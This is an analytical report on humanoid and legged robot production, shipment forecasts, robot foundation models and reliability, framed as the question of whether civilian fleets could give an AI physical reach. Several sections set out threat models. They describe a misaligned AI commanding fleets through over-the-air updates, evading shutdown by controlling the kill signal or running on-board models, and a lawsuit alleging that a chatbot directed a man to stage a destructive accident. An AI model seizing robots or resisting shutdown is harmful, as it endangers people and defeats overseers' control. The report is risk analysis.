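# Mass-produced humanoid and legged robots as a possible source of physical power for AI

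## What does it mean for robots to give an AI physical reach?

A humanoid robot has a torso, arms and usually two legs, and is meant to work in places and with tools designed for people. Some market counts also include models with a wheeled base. A robot dog, or quadruped, walks on four legs. Companies now sell tens of thousands of humanoids and robot dogs a year to civilian customers, and most makers can connect to their machines over a network after the sale. The AI models that steer these robots are also improving. Some researchers therefore ask whether a large civilian fleet could let an advanced AI act on the physical world without human help.

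### The machines

The roboticist Rodney Brooks, in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, traces humanoids back to WABOT-1, which Waseda University in Tokyo built in the early 1970s. Honda unveiled its walking robot ASIMO in 2000, and the American company Boston Dynamics introduced Atlas in 2013. Robot dogs balance more easily than humanoids because they have four legs, and they are already in regular commercial use. *Spot*, Boston Dynamics' product page for its robot dog, lists factory inspection rounds, building-site surveys, visits to radioactive areas and remote investigation for public agencies. Spot can climb a step 30 cm high, higher than an ordinary stair, but it needs an optional arm to pick anything up.

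Makers copy the human shape because stairs, narrow doorways and tool handles fit the human body. IEEE's *Humanoid robots*, a reference page from the engineering association, therefore treats the resemblance as a functional choice. The IFR, the international federation of the robot industry, adds the commercial aim of one general-purpose machine that does many jobs. Brooks quotes the head of the humanoid company Figure as saying that the world could have millions of different robots for unique tasks, or one humanoid for all of them. Brooks thinks the plan depends on hands as good as a person's, and that expecting such hands within decades is fantasy. He has a stake in the argument, since his own company sells wheeled warehouse robots. Stairs and doors also remain a problem. Jonathan Hurst of Agility Robotics answered "Not reliably" when a reporter for Quanta Magazine's *Why Do Humanoid Robots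 Still Struggle With the Small Stuff?* (2026) asked whether the firm's robot could handle any staircase or doorway.

The robots on sale differ a good deal in strength. The table compares Spot with two humanoids: the G1, which the Chinese maker Unitree sells from $13,500, and the 2026 version of Atlas. The details for Atlas come from a Boston Dynamics specification sheet (2026).

| | Spot | Unitree G1 | Atlas |
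|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 34 kg | about 35 kg | 90 kg |
| Load | 14 kg on its back | about 2–3 kg per arm | 50 kg briefly, 30 kg sustained |
| Battery life | 90 minutes | about 2 hours | 4 hours, or 2 with heavy lifting |
| Sensing | all-round, to 4 metres | depth camera and 3D laser scanner | all-round cameras, touch in fingers and palm |

An electric motor drives each joint. The G1 has between 23 and 43 motors, depending on the version, and Atlas has 56 degrees of freedom. In the motors that made modern walking robots possible, the current tracks the force closely enough that the motor can also serve as a force sensor, and controlled springiness lets the joint absorb impacts without breaking. Cameras and laser scanners measure the distance to walls, objects and people. The battery limits how long the robot can work before it needs a recharge or a fresh pack.

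The on-board computer has to keep the robot upright because balancing cannot wait for a distant server to respond. As Quanta Magazine explains, engineers used to write equations for each movement, but now they train a neural network on a huge number of simulated attempts until it learns to turn readings from the body into motor commands. The larger AI models that decide what the robot should do can run on the robot or on a remote machine.

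### Robot foundation models

Most robots at work today repeat one job. Engineers program the sequence or train a network for that job alone, and they have to do this again for each new job. A robot foundation model is a large AI model that turns camera images and plain-language instructions into robot movements across many tasks. The leading type is the vision-language-action model. The survey *Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotics* (2025) uses that name only for models that generate the movements themselves, not for those that choose from a fixed set of ready-made skills. The difference affects what an AI could do with a robot, because a fixed set limits the robot to actions its programmers foresaw.

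The Physical AI Safety Institute's *The Case for Physical AI Safety* (2026), a white paper from a new American non-profit, describes a popular way to train a model to control a robot. Developers start with a model that can already answer questions about pictures. It writes its answers in tokens, which are small units from a fixed vocabulary. The developers make the tokens it uses least stand for robot movements. They then record people steering a robot by remote control through various tasks, and train the model on the recordings until it can take the camera images and a written instruction and output the movements the person had the robot make. The finished model keeps some of the general knowledge it had before this training.

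In *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*, Parada (2026) describes a humanoid running Google DeepMind's current system. Told to put a watering can into the green bin on the bottom shelf, the robot walks to the table, picks up the can, steps over to the shelves and places it in the bin. One model controls the robot's movement. A second model plans longer jobs by breaking them into steps, passing each step to the first model and checking the result. It can also coordinate several robots. Parada concedes that the robots still need to move faster.

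These models can also transfer from one robot body to another. A smaller Google DeepMind model, which runs on the robot's own computer, adapts to a new two-armed robot with a few hours of data. In October 2026 the start-up Dream Labs announced, in *Zero-Shot to New Robots* (2026), a model that anyone can use over the internet and that operates two-armed robots it was not trained on. With such software, a robot's intelligence can more easily come from someone other than its maker. The models' reliability lags behind their generality, however. The Physical AI Safety Institute puts typical published success rates at 80 to 90 per cent in controlled tests, and expects more failures outside them.

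### The question of physical reach

An AI system without a body can write, calculate, send messages and operate other software, but it usually needs a person to move a box or open a valve that no computer controls. Physical reach is the amount and kind of physical action that an AI can bring about without a person agreeing to carry it out. Hiring or deceiving a courier therefore adds nothing to an AI's physical reach. Alt, Burns-Mill and Nelson, who launched a robot-safety laboratory in 2026, write that digital intelligence currently acts on the physical world "only through human hands".

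Needing a person to act is a check on an AI, because people refuse, make mistakes, grow suspicious or lose interest. The Physical AI Safety Institute illustrates this with a case now in litigation. Google's Gemini chatbot allegedly gave a man the address of a storage unit at Miami International Airport and told him to stage an accident that would destroy a truck, its records and any witnesses. The man waited, no truck came, and he went home. The institute argues that a robot under the model's control would have removed the need for a person. But the alleged facts also suggest that a robot may not be necessary, since a conversation was enough to bring a man to the site. The institute grants that today's AI systems could more easily get people to act than do the same thing with a robot. It also notes that the alleged behaviour grew out of a long exchange with one user, and knows of no evidence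 that current models pursue such aims unprompted.

Other machines already give software some physical reach. Alt and colleagues count drones, self-driving cars and automated factories as physical AI too. But a car is confined to roads, and a factory line makes only what it was built to make. A capable humanoid could in principle open doors, climb stairs and use whatever tools it found, so its owners would have installed a general-purpose body that could be put to uses they hadn't planned.

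The civilian market matters even if no army ever builds robots for an AI. *Averting a Robot Catastrophe* (Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues, 2025), from the research organisation RAND, sets aside war robots that states build for themselves and looks at machines that people buy for ordinary work. It warns that millions of such robots might be "a software update away" from serving a hostile AI. Makers can send updates over the air, meaning that the new software reaches robots through a network and installs itself without anyone touching them. Vermeer and colleagues worry about human-level general AI in robots with high mobility, skilled hands and powerful onboard computers, though they think the benefits of robots outweigh the risks in most settings. Unitree labels the G1 a civilian robot and asks buyers not to modify it dangerously, but this request depends on the buyer's goodwill.

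### Four conditions

A civilian robot fleet would give an AI substantial physical reach only if enough robots existed, they could do things that matter, whether useful or harmful, one party could command many of them at once, and people could not stop them quickly.

Vermeer used a similar structure in Scientific American in 2025, on whether AI could cause human extinction. The RAND team concluded that an AI could do so only if it had that objective, controlled key physical systems, could win human help while hiding its actions, and could carry on without people. Physical reach is more a matter of degree, but the conditions still multiply. Suppose one party commands 100,000 robots, each as productive as a human worker, and nobody recharges them. On two-hour batteries they deliver 200,000 hours of work, roughly what 100 people do in a year. The total falls to what ten people do in a year if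 only one robot in ten obeys, or if all of them obey but their owners switch them off after twelve minutes.

The physical power an AI could gain from robots depends on where they are and what they can lift, as well as how many there are. A few machines inside a power station could do more damage than thousands in showrooms, and a count of humanoids includes both a G1, which holds two or three kilograms in an arm, and an Atlas, which lifts fifty. But without large numbers of robots somewhere, an AI could achieve only local effects, of the kind that a handful of hired people could produce.

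Robots need to be much more reliable to replace human labour than to cause harmful disruption. A robot that keeps a warehouse running has to succeed at nearly every step for months, while one that blocks a corridor only has to stand there. Evidence that robots are clumsy is therefore a stronger reason to doubt that they can replace human labour than to doubt that they can cause disruption.

A fleet is all the robots that one maker or operator can command through the same systems. If 100,000 owners each controlled one robot through a separate system, an AI would have to persuade each owner or break into each system, and early failures would alert the other owners. Commercial pressure favours shared systems. When Boston Dynamics (2026) launched the new Atlas, it advertised that a task learned by one robot can pass to the entire fleet at once, which customers have good reason to want. If a person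 or AI with the necessary access introduced a harmful behaviour, the same feature would spread it just as fast.

The ability to stop a fleet is the condition most closely tied to the others. The link that lets a maker command every robot creates the danger, but it may also let the maker halt them all, provided that the right people still control it. Cutting the link would stop a robot that relies on a remote server for its decisions, but it might not stop one that carries its own model. Makers have ordinary reasons to put models on board, chiefly slow or broken connections. Alt and colleagues point out that shutting down a deployed fleet could then require visits to many warehouses, hospitals and homes. Batteries limit how long some robots can keep running, and a G1 left alone should run flat in about two hours. Atlas, however, walks to a charging station and changes its own battery, so people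 would have to cut power to the station or block the robot's way.

### Three cases that people often confuse

Discussions of dangerous robots often conflate three situations with different causes. In the first, an AI directs robots against everyone's wishes, including those of the company that made it. Researchers call the underlying fault misalignment, meaning that the system pursues goals its developers and users did not intend. In the second, a person, company or government uses an AI-run fleet against other people, and the AI does what its controller asks. The third is an accident in which a shared fault makes many robots in a fleet misbehave together, though no person or AI intends harm.

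Human misuse of robots includes abuse by their owners as well as criminal break-ins. In *Embodied AI*, a study of mostly civilian uses, Perlo, Robey and colleagues (2025) include attackers who trick a robot's AI model into ignoring its safety rules. They also argue that ownership of robots could concentrate economic and political power, perhaps enough to assist a coup. Alt and colleagues explain that coups have always needed willing soldiers, and that automated forces would cut the number of people who must agree from thousands to a few. The robots in such a coup might be working exactly as designed for their lawful owner.

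Robots can hurt people without anyone intending it. Perlo and colleagues imagine a group of robots that get caught in a jam and run people over while trying to free themselves. The Physical AI Safety Institute worries more about models that pass their tests and then cause unexpected harm in use than about frequent, visible failures, because nobody would buy robots that failed that way. If thousands of robots run the same model, such a fault can appear in many places at once and look like an attack for a time.

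Evidence about one case is often weak evidence about another. A security researcher who takes over a robot shows that outsiders can command it, but not whether any AI would try to. An injury on a factory floor proves that the machine is strong enough to hurt someone, but it is not evidence of intent.

The remedy also depends on the cause of the harm. After an accident, the maker, the owners and the authorities all want the robots to stop, and nothing resists them. If the maker is misusing the fleet, the off switch is controlled by the party that needs to be stopped. If a misaligned AI is directing the robots, the maker would want to shut them off, but the AI might already control the system that sends the signal.

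*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four crisis exercises in which RAND ran into this problem. Participants played senior US security officials facing a huge cyberattack of unknown origin, in which robots, drones and controls for water and power came under hostile direction. They favoured very different and incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or an AI out of human control. In the second round they learned that uncontrolled AI agents were responsible, and many doubted that any response would work by then. The exercises record what informed people would want to do, but cannot establish what would succeed. Whoever was to blame, the participants wanted a plan to identify, track and shut down compromised systems, including robots, and they believed that the United States had no such plan.

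## How many humanoid and legged robots are being built, and how many are forecast?

Makers shipped an estimated 13,000 to 18,000 humanoids worldwide in 2025, and more than 38,000 in the first nine months of 2026. Chinese companies built most of them. These numbers are still small for a manufacturing industry. MERICS, a German institute that studies China, reports that Chinese factories produced 12,800 humanoids in 2025 and 556,000 industrial robots, most of which stay in one place and do one job. But shipments are growing quickly. Unitree, now one of the two largest humanoid makers, sold 410 in all of 2024 and ships about that many every two weeks in 2026.

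### The makers and their factories

AgiBot, a Shanghai company founded in 2023, began mass production of its current models in 2025. The market-research firm Omdia estimated that AgiBot shipped 5,168 humanoids that year (TechNode, *China's AgiBot leads global humanoid robot shipments in 2025, Omdia says*, 2026). AgiBot told Global Times that it had built 20,000 in total by September 2026 (*Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth*, 2026).

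AgiBot's output seems to have levelled off during 2026, however. Counterpoint Research (2026), another market-research firm, estimated that AgiBot shipped 9,700 robots in the first half of the year, or 4,850 a quarter. According to Counterpoint's third-quarter figures, published in *Мировые поставки гуманоидных роботов превысили 38 000 экземпляров* (2026) on the Russian news site Infox.ru, AgiBot shipped 28.8 per cent of a little over 16,000 robots, or about 4,600. Total shipments by all makers were about 45 per cent higher than the quarterly average for the first half, so the growth came from other makers.

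Unitree, based in Hangzhou, sold five humanoids in 2023 and 410 in 2024, according to Gasgoo's *Unitree Robotics IPO Reaches Key Milestone*, which draws on Unitree's listing prospectus. Unitree says it delivered over 5,500 in 2025. Counterpoint's estimates for 2026 add up to more than 11,000 in nine months.

UBTECH of Shenzhen, which sells mainly to car and electronics factories, shipped about 1,000 humanoids in 2025 and about as many in the first half of 2026. Its 19.8 per cent share of third-quarter shipments works out at about 3,200 robots. Counterpoint attributes this growth to a new line of lifelike robots that interact with visitors, so it is weak evidence that factories want more humanoids. UBTECH has nevertheless raised its 2026 target for its factory model, the Walker S, from 2,000–3,000 robots to 5,000.

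Western makers ship far fewer humanoids than the leading Chinese companies. Eurasia Magazine's *Chinese firms lead global humanoid robot production in 2025* reports Omdia's estimate that Tesla, Figure and Agility Robotics each shipped between 150 and 500 humanoids in 2025. Chinese companies took the top five places in Counterpoint's rankings for the first three quarters of 2026. The company in fifth place shipped 650 robots in the first half and about 800 in the third quarter, so on Counterpoint's figures Tesla, Figure, Agility, Apptronik, 1X and Boston Dynamics must each have shipped fewer. Some Western makers have industrial orders for later dates. For example, Agility's robots will start work at a Kansas farm-equipment plant in 2027, according to HumanoidMegaHub's *The global humanoid robot index*.

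Tesla has the largest factory plan. Elon Musk told investors on 21 October 2026 that Tesla had started early production of its Optimus humanoid in Fremont (Owens, 2026, *Tesla begins humanoid production in California*). Tesla had installed most of a production line that could make a million robots a year, and Musk thought reaching this rate would take "a year, maybe longer". Customers should receive their first robots in 2027, initially for industrial work.

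Musk's earlier targets are a reason for caution. In March 2025 he told Tesla employees that he hoped to build about 5,000 Optimus robots that year. Omdia's estimate for 2025 was at most 500, and Counterpoint's was just under 5 per cent of a world total of 16,000, or fewer than 800.

Unitree is planning on a smaller scale. An English translation of its March 2026 filing, posted by saranormous (2026), lists four projects, together worth about $580 million, to be funded by its stock-market listing. The largest share, $279 million, is for AI models to control robots, while $86 million is for a new manufacturing base. Unitree evidently expects software to limit its sales more than factory space will.

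### Falling prices and smaller robots

The average price of a Unitree humanoid fell from 593,400 yuan (about $85,000) in 2023 to 167,600 yuan (about $25,000) in 2025, according to Robotics and Automation News (2026). Much of the drop came from a shift to smaller robots. The five sold in 2023 were full-size H1s, while most later buyers chose the G1. Unitree has since released the even smaller R1 Air, which Yicai Global's *Unitree Robotics Files for USD608 Million IPO in Shanghai* lists at 29,900 yuan (about $4,300).

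The research firm IDC puts the average price across the whole market at just under $30,000 in the first half of 2026, down from about $37,000 a year earlier (Koetsier, 2026, *Humanoid Robot Shipments Jump 432%, China Has 95% Market Share*). *Chinese humanoid robots dominate the market with thousands shipped a year* (Chan, 2026) reports that Morgan Stanley estimated an average of $46,000 for 2025 and expects about $21,000 by 2050. IDC's average is already more than halfway from Morgan Stanley's 2025 estimate to its 2050 forecast, so the two firms are probably averaging different mixes of robots.

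Very cheap models raise the count of humanoids without adding much strength. In *Global Humanoid Robot Installations Reach 16,000 Units in 2025* (2026), Counterpoint describes Bumi, a small Chinese humanoid that costs less than $1,600. Its makers designed it to move well and keep people company rather than to do jobs. At the other end of the range, the start-up Matrix Robotics charges about $99,000 for a 1.7-metre-tall robot with dexterous hands.

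### Why the counts disagree

For 2025, Omdia counted about 13,000 humanoids, Counterpoint 16,000 and IDC more than 18,000. The counts differ partly because Omdia and IDC count shipments, meaning robots delivered in a period, while Counterpoint's figure for that year counts installations, meaning robots put into use. Tesla, for example, had no outside customers for Optimus, so any robots it used in its own buildings were installed without a sale.

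The firms also disagree about which machines are humanoid. IDC includes robots with a wheeled base, and in *From Task Execution to Value Creation* (2026) expects them to be among the fastest-growing types. Unitree leaves its own wheeled, two-armed robots out of its humanoid total. This choice can change which company ranks first. According to *AGIBOT Ranks #1 Global Humanoid Shipments 2025*, from the trade site Robotics Press, about 3,588 of AgiBot's first 5,000 robots walk and 1,412 are mobile manipulators, which are arms mounted on a moving base. If these figures are right, AgiBot was ahead of Unitree in Omdia's ranking only because Omdia counted the mobile manipulators.

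Unitree disputed that ranking for another reason. Omdia's report, which AgiBot publicised in early January 2026, credited Unitree with 4,200 shipments. On 22 January, Unitree said it had delivered more than 5,500 humanoids to end customers in 2025, excluding undelivered orders, and built more than 6,500, according to Shen's *Unitree says 2025 humanoid robot shipments topped 5,500, beating forecasts*. Caixin Global's *Unitree Defends Robot Sales as Rival Claims Market Crown* (2026) attributes the dispute to a lack of common standards, including for what counts as mass production.

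Unitree knew its own sales, but it was preparing to list on the stock market and so had a reason to want first place. Its prospectus records 5,632 humanoids sold from 2023 to 2025, according to China Daily's *Unitree IPO draws spotlight to China's fast-growing humanoid robot sector* (2026). Subtracting the 415 that Gasgoo gives for the first two years leaves 5,217 for 2025. That is about 300 fewer than the deliveries Unitree announced, perhaps because it delivered some robots before it booked the sale. Omdia's original estimate was still about 1,000 too low. By June 2026, Omdia was crediting both companies with more than 5,000.

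The estimates for the first half of 2026 differ just as much. GDN Online reports the figures from Smart Analytics Global, a Californian research firm, and Koetsier reports IDC's. The last row is the total minus the two leaders' figures.

| Humanoids shipped, January to June 2026 | Smart Analytics Global | Counterpoint | IDC |
|---|---|---|---|
| All makers | 19,100 | over 22,000 | nearly 25,000 |
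| AgiBot | 8,400 | 9,700 | over 8,600 |
| Unitree | 5,900 | over 7,000 | about 5,000 |
| Everyone else | 4,800 | over 5,000 | about 11,000 |

IDC has the highest total, although its combined figure for the two leaders is the lowest of the three, so its extra robots all come from smaller companies. IDC's inclusion of wheeled models may explain part of the gap. The rest may be hard to check, since China had more than 140 humanoid makers in 2025. ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) reports an even higher number from a Chinese industry alliance, which claims that Chinese companies alone shipped over 30,000 humanoids in those six months.

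Counterpoint and Smart Analytics Global agree more closely with each other. Forbes noticed that they list the same five companies in the same order and both give Unitree 31 per cent of the market. But Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *China's humanoid robot makers explained* (2026) points out that many such estimates rest on figures reported by the robot makers. The two firms may therefore be repeating the same numbers, which would make their agreement weaker evidence.

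The disagreement about smaller makers affects estimates of how much of the world's stock any one company could control. AgiBot and Unitree shipped about three-quarters of the humanoids in the first half of 2026 by Counterpoint's figures, but a little over half by IDC's. Counterpoint's figure for the two fell to 55 per cent in the third quarter, so the market is becoming less concentrated even by its count.

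IDC estimates that customers in China took about 78 per cent of the humanoids shipped in the first half of 2026, leaving some 5,500 for the rest of the world. Unitree depends less on its home market than this average suggests. China Daily reports that the company earned almost 44 per cent of its main-business revenue abroad in 2025.

### Robot dogs

Unitree has sold many more robot dogs than humanoids. According to Gasgoo, it sold 2,403 robot dogs in 2022, at an average price of 38,600 yuan, and 17,946 in the first nine months of 2025. China Daily reports a total of 33,294 for 2023 to 2025, about six dogs for each humanoid. Other companies, including Boston Dynamics and the Chinese firm Deep Robotics, also sell robot dogs, so the world total must be higher.

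Counts of humanoids therefore leave out most of the legged robots that Unitree has sold. The dogs and humanoids in the prospectus, plus Counterpoint's estimate for 2026, add up to about 50,000 machines since the start of 2023. That total excludes dogs sold in 2026 and includes any machines that have since broken or gone into storage. Unitree has probably sold more legged robots than any other company. AgiBot had built 20,000 humanoids by September 2026, less than half Unitree's total.

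Most of Unitree's robot dogs probably have no arm, so they should count for less than humanoids in a tally of machines that could do a wide range of tasks for an AI. They are more relevant to surveillance, obstruction and carrying small loads.

### What the forecasts imply

In early June, Chan reported that Morgan Stanley expected sales of about 28,000 humanoids in China in 2026. By 1 July the bank had raised its forecast to 50,000, according to Liao (2026), in *China humanoid robot commercialization accelerates, shipments to reach 50,000 in 2026*. Counterpoint forecast in August that worldwide shipments would exceed 50,000, and Smart Analytics Global expected about 60,000.

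Counterpoint's forecast now looks modest. By its own count, makers had shipped more than 38,000 humanoids by the end of September, including 16,000 in the third quarter. They need to ship only 12,000 more in the fourth quarter to meet the forecast, and matching the third quarter would bring the total to about 54,000. Smart Analytics Global's forecast is harder to meet. The firm counted 19,100 humanoids in the first half, so makers would need to ship nearly 41,000 in the second.

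The longer forecasts all depend on several more years of fast growth. Smart Analytics Global expects shipments of 500,000 humanoids a year by 2030, 8.3 times its figure for 2026, which implies growth of about 70 per cent a year. At that rate, makers would ship roughly 102,000 humanoids in 2027, 173,000 in 2028 and 294,000 in 2029.

IDC's April forecast for 2030 was similar, at 510,000. By the end of September, IDC had raised it to 750,000, Koetsier reports. Omdia forecasts 2.6 million a year by 2035, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *AgiBot gains lead in world humanoid robot uptrend* (2026).

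| Forecast | Shipments a year | Growth needed each year |
|---|---|---|
| Smart Analytics Global, mid-2026 | 500,000 in 2030 | 70% from 60,000 in 2026 |
| IDC, April 2026 | over 510,000 in 2030 | 95% from 18,000 in 2025 |
| IDC, September 2026 | over 750,000 in 2030 | 111% from 18,000 in 2025 |
| Omdia, January 2026 | 2.6 million in 2035 | 70% from 13,000 in 2025 |

IDC's growth rates look higher partly because they start from 2025 and so include the boom of 2026. If makers ship 60,000 humanoids in 2026, shipments would have to grow 88 per cent a year after that to meet IDC's newer forecast, and 52 per cent a year to meet Omdia's. Omdia also expects annual shipments of advanced robots to pass a million in the early 2030s, which fits the same path. Citigroup's forecast of 1.3 billion robots by 2035 is much larger because it covers robots of all kinds, so it is a poor guide to how many humanoids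 there will be.

A growth rate of 70 per cent would be a sharp slowdown from the 210 per cent that Counterpoint expects for shipments in 2026. The volumes are not implausible either, since half a million humanoids a year is slightly less than the number of industrial robots China already makes. The forecasters are more cautious than Musk. IDC's forecast of 750,000 covers every maker in the world in 2030, while Musk expects a single Tesla line to be capable of making a million a year by about the end of 2027. IDC must be assuming that the line will be late, mostly idle, or both.

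These forecasts are hard to test beyond such comparisons. IDC lists drivers such as better hardware, wider uses and leasing, but its public summary contains no model for getting from them to 510,000 robots. The recent record offers some support, since analysts' estimates have mostly been too low and Counterpoint's January 2026 prediction that cumulative humanoid installations would pass 100,000 by 2027 seems likely to come true. But this record covers a single boom. Analysts who raise their forecasts when sales rise may be extrapolating from the latest quarter, and that error wouldn't show until growth slowed.

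### Shipments and working robots

The number of robots that an AI could use is the installed base, meaning all the working robots still in use, rather than annual shipments. The installed base grows with each delivery and shrinks as robots break, wear out or are put away unused.

If shipments followed Smart Analytics Global's growth path, makers would ship about 1.13 million humanoids from 2026 to 2030. If each robot lasted exactly three years, only the roughly 970,000 shipped in 2028 or later would still work at the end of 2030. With a two-year life, the figure would be about 790,000. Lifespan makes only a moderate difference because shipments grow so fast that nearly half of all the humanoids ever shipped by then would be less than a year old.

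How long robots last would matter much more if shipments stopped growing. At a constant 60,000 shipments a year, the number in use would level off at 180,000 if robots lasted three years and 120,000 if they lasted two. A fleet of millions therefore requires shipments to keep growing into the 2030s, or robots that last far longer than three years.

The world probably had around 50,000 working humanoids at the end of September 2026, from many makers and in very different sizes. Counterpoint's figures of 16,000 installations in 2025 and 38,000 shipments in the first nine months of 2026 give a rough ceiling of 54,000. Some of those robots will have failed, though a few hundred or thousand older ones may still work.

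### Is production running ahead of demand?

Factories can build more humanoids than customers have found a use for. Li (2026), in *China's humanoid robot race, Part 1*, writes that mass production is ahead of proven demand, and that the robots have yet to show they work reliably and cheaply enough to justify the scale. By June 2026 Matrix Robotics had about 1,000 orders and had built a few hundred robots, but said it could deliver 5,000 within the year. The investor Chibo Tang, quoted by Chan, thinks uses are still too limited for makers to start real mass production. The Chinese government warned of a possible bubble in 2025.

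Unitree's listing prospectus, *首次公开发行股票并在科创板上市招股说明书* (2026), contains some of the best evidence, because a company seeking investors has to disclose its risks. Revenue growth slowed to 68 per cent in the first quarter of 2026, after revenue had more than tripled each year on average between 2023 and 2025. Profit excluding one-off items fell by 53 per cent from the same quarter a year earlier. The company warns that demand from firms that rent out robots may fall, setting off a price war.

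Unitree's underlying profit probably did not grow in the first nine months of 2026, although Global Times reports that its revenue rose by 56 per cent and its net profit by 271 per cent. Profit for 2025 was unusually low because Unitree took a charge of 349 million yuan that year for shares given to employees. Leaving out such one-off items, it earned 431 million yuan in the first nine months of 2025, and it reported 387 million for the same months of 2026. Counterpoint estimates that Unitree shipped about twice as many humanoids in those nine months of 2026 as in all of 2025, so it is earning less on each robot.

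Who buys the robots is a further reason for doubt. IDC found that 69 per cent of humanoids shipped in the first half of 2026 went to laboratories, classrooms, exhibition stages and government data centres, down from 84 per cent a year earlier. Counterpoint puts entertainment, research and data production at over 60 per cent, manufacturing at 13 per cent and warehouses at 5 per cent. Rental companies own many of the performing robots, and a robot counts as shipped when the company takes delivery, even if nobody hires it.

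Some of the demand comes from data-collection centres, which buy humanoids to record training examples for robot foundation models. Caixin Global mentions such centres in Sichuan and Guangxi among the customers behind UBTECH's deals of more than 1.1 billion yuan in 2025. These purchases are meant to help make later robots more useful, and they could stop if the models fail to improve or if developers find cheaper ways to collect data.

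Smart Analytics Global gives a much more favourable account of the same six months. It found that industrial and commercial uses made up more than 70 per cent of shipments, up from about 50 per cent a year earlier, according to TechRepublic's *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge 272% as Chinese Vendors Capture 97% Share*. The gap between this finding and Counterpoint's is too large to come from counting errors alone. "Commercial" may well include robots that shops, theme parks and rental firms use to entertain visitors, which Counterpoint would count as performance or service. If so, the figure is evidence that businesses are paying for humanoids, but not that the robots are replacing workers.

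There are signs of real demand too. Counterpoint attributes most of the growth in the third quarter to service jobs in shops, amusement parks and public transport. It expects the Chinese park operator Chimelong to have close to 1,000 AgiBot robots by the end of 2026. The maker Galbot and the delivery company Meituan have moved their pharmacy robots from a trial to regular operation. Most projects in factories and warehouses are still experiments, and Counterpoint expects wider use in the first half of 2027. In January it forecast that logistics, manufacturing and the car industry would take 72 per cent of installations in 2027. Manufacturing and warehouses took only 18 per cent of shipments in the first half of 2026, so the mix of customers would have to change very quickly for that forecast to hold.

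State buyers could keep factories producing even if private customers lost interest. Morgan Stanley found that many of China's 2025 orders, which totalled over 2 billion yuan, came from state-owned enterprises, and the country's five-year plan to 2030 supports the industry. The result might be a large fleet of robots kept mostly in training centres and exhibition halls. If the state also stopped buying, many of the 140 makers would probably close. Fewer robots would then be built, but each surviving company would control a larger share of them.

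## What work can these robots do, and what stops them?

Most humanoids sold in 2025 and 2026 entertain people, guide visitors or help researchers collect data. Counterpoint Research puts service and guidance at about 19 per cent of shipments in the first half of 2026, slightly more than manufacturing and logistics combined.

Different models do different jobs. Unitree's G1 sells mainly for research and teaching. AgiBot's small X2 is common among the robots rented out as performers in China, while its G2 works on production lines for consumer electronics and car parts. Gizmochina (2026) also lists hospitality and security patrols among the uses of AgiBot's robots. Few of these robots work in homes yet. At least two companies have promised to ship humanoids to homes in 2026, according to the Physical AI Safety Institute, but Smart Analytics Global doubts that household robots will reach a mass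 market within five years.

Robots for factories cost far more than the average humanoid. UBTECH, whose factory models work in the car, electronics, semiconductor and aircraft industries, sold 1,079 full-size humanoids in 2025, according to the Shenzhen Development and Reform Commission's *UBTECH leads world in full-size*. They brought in 41 per cent of the company's 2 billion yuan revenue, or roughly 760,000 yuan (about $110,000) per robot. That figure may include software and installation, but it is more than four times Unitree's average price. At that price a robot has to replace a lot of paid labour before it is worth buying.

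Counterpoint and Smart Analytics Global disagree about how several thousand robots are used. Counterpoint assigns 37 per cent of its total for those six months, or about 8,100 robots, to service, manufacturing and logistics. Smart Analytics Global assigns 70 per cent of its own total, or about 13,400, to industrial and commercial uses. If the two firms counted much the same machines, Smart Analytics Global must have classed about 5,000 robots as industrial or commercial that Counterpoint put under entertainment, research or data.

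Both figures could be right if Counterpoint sorts robots by what they do and Smart Analytics Global sorts them by who pays for them. Smart Analytics Global would then count companies that run data-collection centres as commercial customers, along with the rental firms. Counterpoint's method is the better guide to what the robots can do, and its figures show that about 4,000 humanoids went to factories and warehouses in those six months.

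### Robots in regular work

Shipment figures can show where robots went without measuring how much work they finished. Counterpoint reports groups of AgiBot robots at the electronics manufacturer Longcheer and the car-parts maker Joyson, and a successful test of Galbot's robots on production lines at the battery company CATL, but gives no output figures or failure rates for any of them. TechRepublic cautions that Smart Analytics Global's shipment numbers alone do not prove that humanoids are ready for wide use.

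Amazon has far more experience of running robots. Wilkins (2026) reports in *Amazon Has Now Deployed Over 1 Million Robots* that the company has deployed over a million. That is about 20 times the number of working humanoids in the world. Amazon is also giving its machines more general AI. In June 2026 it unveiled a mobile warehouse robot that responds to conversational instructions, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Amazon unveils new AI warehouse robot in US$12 billion Europe push* (2026).

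Even Amazon has dropped a robot soon after announcing it. *Introducing Blue Jay and Project Eluna* (Greenawalt, 2025) presented Blue Jay, a system that coordinates several robotic arms, in October 2025. Four months later, Amazon added a notice that it no longer used Blue Jay in its operations, though the underlying technology would be used elsewhere. The notice gives no reason, so cost or a poor fit with the warehouses may have mattered as much as reliability. A humanoid would have a harder job than Blue Jay, which didn't have to walk or balance and worked in buildings that Amazon controlled.

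The Japanese company Telexistence has placed over 300 robots with convenience-store chains, according to AWS's *Bringing a Frontier World Model to the Convenience Store*. It is now testing a world model, an AI model that predicts, before the robot acts, what will happen. AWS supplies the computing for this experiment, so it has a reason to present the results favourably. Still, 300 robots in shops are better evidence of useful work than a much larger number at exhibitions.

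Robots in regular work often need people to help them when they get stuck. In ChinaTalk's *Why Robots are Coming*, Ryan Julian, a roboticist who worked on large robot models at Google DeepMind, describes how driverless taxis get this help. As he understands it, a Waymo car that cannot work out where to go pulls over and calls a support centre, where staff tell it what to do next without driving it themselves. He thinks a little human help of this kind can make an imperfect machine commercially useful.

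The amount of human help the robots need depends heavily on how often they fail. Suppose 1,000 robots each attempt one task a minute and fail at one in ten, and a person takes a minute to fix each failure. The fleet then needs 100 people on duty at all times. If the robots fail at only one task in a hundred, it needs ten. An AI that seized the fleet would probably lose these helpers, and would have to fix the failures itself or do without the robots that got stuck.

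### Why success rates fall over long jobs

The published success rates of 80 to 90 per cent for robot foundation models apply to single tasks in controlled tests. Most real jobs involve many tasks in sequence. If any failure ruins the job, a robot that succeeds at each step 90 per cent of the time will complete a ten-step job in only about 35 per cent of its attempts (0.9^10).

| Success rate per step | Ten-step jobs finished | Hundred-step jobs finished |
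|---|---|---|
| 80% | 11% | almost none |
| 90% | 35% | 0.003% |
| 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

Raising a robot's success rate on each step from 90 to 99 per cent makes ten-step jobs practical, but hundred-step jobs need another tenfold cut in failures, to one in a thousand steps.

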